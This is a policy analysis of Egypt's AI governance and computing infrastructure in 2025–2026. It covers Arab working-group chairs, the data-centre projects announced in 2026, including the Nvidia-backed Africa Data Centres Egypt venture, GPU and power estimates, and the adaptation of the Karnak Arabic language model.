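Egypt has gained a formal role in writing common Arab rules, one of the aims of the governance pillar. On 31 July 2026 a new Arab committee on AI and emerging technologies elected Egypt to chair two of its six working groups, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026). The AI governance group will draft guidance and ways to put the Arab Charter for AI Ethics into practice, and the quantum computing group will draft an Arab strategy. In January Egypt had hosted the ministers' meeting that ordered the committee's creation, and in May it hosted the committee's first meeting. The chairs give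 Egypt influence over the drafts, but the groups had only just begun work.

Both AFTE, which wants rules that people can enforce, and Farahat, the lead expert on UNESCO's assessment of Egypt, criticise the domestic rules. Farahat is much more positive and praises the country's "remarkable advances", but still concludes that it needs comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and ethics. The criticism is more convincing because it comes from someone so close to the official process.

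Farahat's narrower complaint, that Egypt has no national guidelines on AI in research, is weaker because the same article reports that the Supreme Council of Universities adopted a second edition of its guidelines on AI in higher education and scientific research in February 2025. The lack of specific rules for neurotechnology, which can collect data directly from a person's brain, is a stronger criticism.

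## Data centres, computing power and the Karnak language model, 2025–2026

Large language models need far more computing power than most of the first strategy's pilots did. The first strategy had no plans for computing power, but the government added them in the second edition.

Part of the government's economic case for expanding computing power is weak. The government cites a finding that when a country's score on a computing index rises by one point, its GDP rises by 1.8%. The figure comes from a white paper promoted by Inspur, a Chinese company that sells servers, and it describes a correlation. Rich countries can afford more computers, so higher GDP could easily be the cause of higher scores. The practical case is stronger because the government wants Egyptian data to stay in the country and some developers had struggled to import GPUs.

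### The infrastructure pillar

Initiative 10 covers data centres and has four actions:

- **Needs assessment:** survey industries about the computing they use, find the gaps and write a five-year needs report
- **National data centre:** plan and design local data centres and choose how to carry out the plan
- **Hyperscalers:** negotiate with the large cloud companies, agree on a form of partnership and start projects
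- **Hardware:** work out each year's needs, negotiate with at least two manufacturers and sign long-term contracts

The only output listed for the national data centre is an implementation plan, so the government could complete that action without building anything. Construction appears only under the hyperscaler partnerships. The government also seems not to have decided how many centres it wanted, since it writes of "this/these data center(s)". The explanations often don't match the actions. In the paragraph on buying hardware, the government praises the construction of an advanced data centre but never mentions a contract or a manufacturer.

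Initiative 11 covers cloud computing, which lets organisations rent computers over the internet. The government plans to find out what ministries and state-owned companies need, then negotiate lower prices with cloud providers. It also promises tax subsidies, money for supercomputers, secure data storage and incentives for universities to use the cloud.

Under initiative 12, the government would extend optical fibre, upgrade mobile base stations, start 5G pilots and try out shared networks with neighbouring countries. Initiative 13 is meant to limit the electricity all this equipment uses. It includes national efficiency standards for data centres, better building design, solar power and the use of AI to manage the electricity grid.

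None of the four initiatives gives a number of GPUs, a power capacity, a budget or a completion date for the data centres. Neither do the strategy's main indicators, which list "data centers/computing resources for AI development" without an amount. The only infrastructure indicator with a number is an average download speed of at least 60 megabits per second. Almost any new data centre would therefore count as progress, however late it was completed.

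### Data-centre projects announced in 2026

Companies and ministries announced several large projects in 2026. As far as public reports show, none had gone beyond proposals, permits or signed agreements by November.

| Month | Project | Announced investment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Renergy Group, South Sinai | $1 billion | Proposed |
| June | Hassan Allam | $400 million in the first phase | Licensed |
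| September | Africa Data Centres Egypt | $1 billion at full size | Agreements signed |
| October | Five to seven "mega data centres" | – | Proposed |
| November | Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom, New Administrative Capital | $750 million | Proposed |

In March the investment minister met the Renergy Group alliance to discuss a data centre at El-Tor, South Sinai, that would run on renewable energy, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt eyes $1 bln data centre, green hydrogen facility with Renergy Group* (2026). The alliance also wants to build a plant there that could make up to 400,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year. NewsBase reported that the ministry asked for feasibility studies, technical designs and a financing structure, so the proposal was at a very early stage.

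The group brings together Egypt's National Organisation for Military Production, Green Tech Egypt and the Bahraini company OAK Holdings. It specialises in turning waste into energy and large renewable projects. That experience would help with the power supply, but running a data centre for international cloud customers requires different expertise.

On 15 June the NTRA signed a licence agreement with the data-centre arm of Hassan Allam, an Egyptian construction group. The Egyptian Gazette's *$400m data centre project to boost Egypt's digital ambitions* (2026) reported that the company planned to invest $400 million in the first phase. The licence covers data centres and cloud services, according to Moawad's *MCIT Backs $400 Million Data Centre Investment to Boost Digital Hub Ambitions* (2026). It permits the company to operate but does not show that the company has raised the money.

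Less than a week later, the government was preparing a separate national strategy for data centres and cloud computing, as Moawad reported in *Egypt Targets AI and Cloud Investment with National Data Centre Strategy* (2026). The president had ordered the work, which involved the communications and electricity ministries, among others. Including the electricity ministry makes sense because data centres need a grid connection as well as a licence. But the timing was awkward, because the NTRA had licensed a $400 million project before the national plan was ready.

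In October Egypt had plans for between five and seven "mega data centres", with construction spread over four or five years, and hoped that some would be exporting services by 2030, according to Whitehead's *Egypt Plans Up to Seven 'Mega Data Centres', Targets Exports by 2030* (2026). It is unclear whether this total includes the projects already announced. The schedule would run until 2030 or 2031, so any exports by 2030 would have to come from the first centres to open.

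Egypt's location is the best argument for the export plan. Many of the undersea cables between Europe and Asia cross the country, which gives a data centre there short routes to customers on both continents. This matters most for services that have to respond quickly. A company training a model can tolerate a slight delay and will probably care more about the price of electricity.

In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI and data centre in the New Administrative Capital, east of Cairo. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026) describes both companies as American in its headline but calls Magnom "Saudi-backed" in its text.

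The four projects with a price total $3.15 billion, several times the size of the proposed national AI fund. If they go ahead, private investors will pay for most of the computing power the strategy calls for and decide much of what gets built.

### The Nvidia project

Africa Data Centres Egypt is the most detailed of these plans. Three companies signed the agreement to create it on 8 September 2026. Vodafone Business, the corporate arm of the telecoms company, will provide cloud services and bring in business customers. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company, will run the centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips. Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian engineering company, will handle construction and power.

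AFP reported in *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026), published by The Peninsula, that the partners would start with a 20-megawatt facility worth $200 million, in a first phase lasting three years. They aim to reach 200 megawatts and $1 billion, but have set no date for this. Headlines about a 200-megawatt centre refer to this goal, which is ten times the capacity of the first phase.

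All three companies signed an agreement for the data centres, and Cassava and Vodafone Business signed "a separate but related agreement" for an AI centre within the project, according to the Business Times' *Cassava Technologies partners Vodafone and Elsewedy Electric*. Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* also describes the AI centre as one part of a wider project, so some of the 200 megawatts may go to ordinary servers.

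The companies called the AI centre an "AI factory" and announced its "launch", although they had launched only a partnership. This wording has caused some confusion. Whitehead's *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (2026), for example, reported that the companies had launched the centre itself. Two months later, Williams's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (2026) found no public reports of construction milestones or customer contracts.

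The three partners will own the project through a joint venture. Vodafone Egypt, a unit of the South African group Vodacom, will provide some of the money, according to TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026). Its share is about 30%, as McLeod reported in *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (2026), which leaves about 70% for Cassava, Elsewedy and any other investors. Nvidia supplies the technology and is not named as an owner.

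The partners expect the first phase to attract about $200 million in foreign direct investment, according to a statement quoted in tech.africa's *Egypt's first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*. AFP reports $200 million as the value of the whole first facility. The two figures can't both be exactly right if Elsewedy, an Egyptian company, is also investing its own money, so the foreign share is probably overstated or the total understated.

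The companies plan to rent out the GPUs, which they call "GPU-as-a-Service". Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory* describes the partnership as benefiting government bodies, industry and consumers. The government had also promised universities better computing in the strategy's second edition, but researchers may struggle to afford commercial rents. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per GPU, an entire state research grant of about $100,000 would pay for fewer than five GPUs for one year.

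The partners also describe the centre as "sovereign", meaning that customers can store and process their data inside Egypt, which helps organisations comply with Egyptian data rules. The country will still depend on outside companies, since the centre will use American chips and Cassava will operate it.

### How many GPUs 200 megawatts could power

A megawatt measures how much electricity a site can use at any moment. The number of GPUs that 200 megawatts can support depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. For recent Nvidia chips, 2 kilowatts is a reasonable round figure. If the centre used all its power for GPUs, the calculation would be:

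- first phase: 20,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 = 10,000 GPUs
- full size: 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 = 100,000 GPUs

Each GPU could require 1.5 to 3 kilowatts, depending on the chip and the cooling. At that rate, there could be about 6,700 to 13,300 GPUs in the first phase and 67,000 to 133,000 at full size. Any ordinary servers would reduce these numbers.

On the same assumption, the government's 68-GPU computer would need about 136 kilowatts, less than 1% of the first phase's power capacity. The 20-megawatt centre could power nearly 150 times as many GPUs, and the full centre nearly 1,500 times as many.

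Based on the budget announced so far, the partners will probably install far fewer than 100,000 GPUs. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 GPUs would cost $300 million, more than the whole first phase, and 100,000 would cost $3 billion, three times the total investment. The published sums most likely cover mainly buildings and power equipment, with customers or later investors paying for many of the chips.

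Cassava and Nvidia planned to install 12,000 GPUs across Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*. If the four countries received equal shares, Egypt would get 3,000 GPUs, which would use about 6 of the first 20 megawatts. Cassava may have expanded its plans since then.

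### Electricity, chips and the risk of delay

AI data centres can use up to five times as much electricity as conventional ones, and Egypt has been trying for years to close a gap in its power supply, according to Al Bayan's version of an AFP report, *مصر تخطط لإنشاء مركز لبيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي بكلفة مليار دولار* (2026).

A single 200-megawatt data centre running all year would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the roughly 220 that Egypt generates, so total generation is not the main difficulty for one project. Seven centres of that size would use over 12 terawatt-hours, or more than 5%. They would need power day and night, including on summer evenings, when air conditioning raises demand and solar panels produce nothing.

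Electrical connections may cause trouble sooner. Williams identifies Elsewedy's work on substations, cables and transmission lines as a likely bottleneck, because this equipment often delays data centres. But Elsewedy specialises in this work, and its part-ownership of the project gives it a good reason to finish on time.

Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Egypt in early September, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese company Huawei had offered to build a data centre for the country. This led Washington to promote a rival offer from American companies such as Nvidia, according to Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026). The competition probably helps Egypt in the short term, since each side has a reason to offer good terms, but it also means that later chip deliveries could depend on relations with the United States.

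Cassava's record is another reason for caution. Intelligent CIO Africa reported that the company's African programme began with 3,000 GPUs for a centre in South Africa. According to Williams, Cassava promised Nvidia computing there by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026. A similar nine-month delay in Egypt would use up a quarter of the three-year first phase, though it would not ruin the project.

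The project would still be large by African standards. The continent has 360 megawatts of data-centre capacity in use, according to industry figures that Williams cites, with another 238 under construction and 656 planned. The first phase would equal 5.6% of the capacity in use today, and the full project more than half. (Williams describes the 5.6% as a share of "AI-ready" capacity, but the calculation uses the total for all data centres.)

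### Karnak and the national foundation model

The government launched Karnak, its Arabic large language model, in February 2026, well before any of the new data centres could have helped train it. The AIC built Karnak by adapting open models, which other developers have trained and published for anyone to download and modify. The AIC is also piloting a chat service, Karnak Chat.

A language model trained from scratch starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. Developers feed it trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Over time the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

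Developers who adapt a model start with parameters that already work. They can continue the same kind of training on new text, such as a large collection of Arabic, and then fine-tune the model on examples of questions and good answers. The adapted model keeps most of the original's abilities, but it can lose older skills as it learns new ones, so developers usually mix some general text into the new material.

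The difference in cost is enormous. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. Take an imaginary model with 10 billion parameters:

- **From scratch on 10 trillion tokens:** 6 × 10 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²³ calculations
- **Further training on 100 billion tokens:** 6 × 10 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10²¹ calculations

A good recent GPU can realistically perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second. At that rate, a computer with 68 GPUs would take about 255 days to train the model from scratch but less than three days to adapt it. With 10,000 GPUs, training from scratch would take about two days. Older chips could take several times as long. These figures cover only one successful run, and real projects need many experiments first.

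Adapting an open model was therefore a sensible choice for a country with so little computing power. It also gives Egypt some control over the model. The AIC can choose the Arabic training text, adjust the model's behaviour and run it on computers inside the country, and the original developer can't take back a model the centre has already downloaded.

But the original developer chose the design and most of the training data, so the AIC's version may inherit gaps or biases in that data. Many models also split Arabic words into more tokens than English words, which makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process. To keep up with the best models, the centre will have to adapt a newer one every so often, for as long as other developers continue to publish them.

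Another claim is that Karnak ranks first among Arabic models of its size, a comparison that leaves out larger models. The ranking's significance also depends on the type of test, because a model could do very well on exam questions in formal Arabic and still have trouble with the Egyptian dialect.

Whether Karnak meets the goal of a national foundation model depends on which part of the strategy's second edition is used as the standard. The government promises an "indigenous" model and cites the United Arab Emirates' Falcon as an example of what a government-led model can do for industry. Unlike Karnak, Falcon was trained from scratch, by Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

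The detailed plan for initiative 3 is much more modest. It includes a roadmap for "development/tuning" and a screening by AIC staff of existing models from Egypt and abroad. The centre would then fine-tune a suitable model for priority sectors, using local data. The listed outputs are installed computers, a list of uses, datasets and demonstrations, but not a finished foundation model. By that standard, Karnak is the kind of model the government planned.

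To produce a fully Egyptian model, the AIC would need more GPUs, trillions of tokens of good text (far more than most Arabic collections contain) and specialists with experience of very large training runs. Egypt was short of both text and specialists when the OECD reviewed its policy. For tasks such as legal research or answering questions about public services, adapting an existing model with better Egyptian data would probably help users more than training a new one from scratch.
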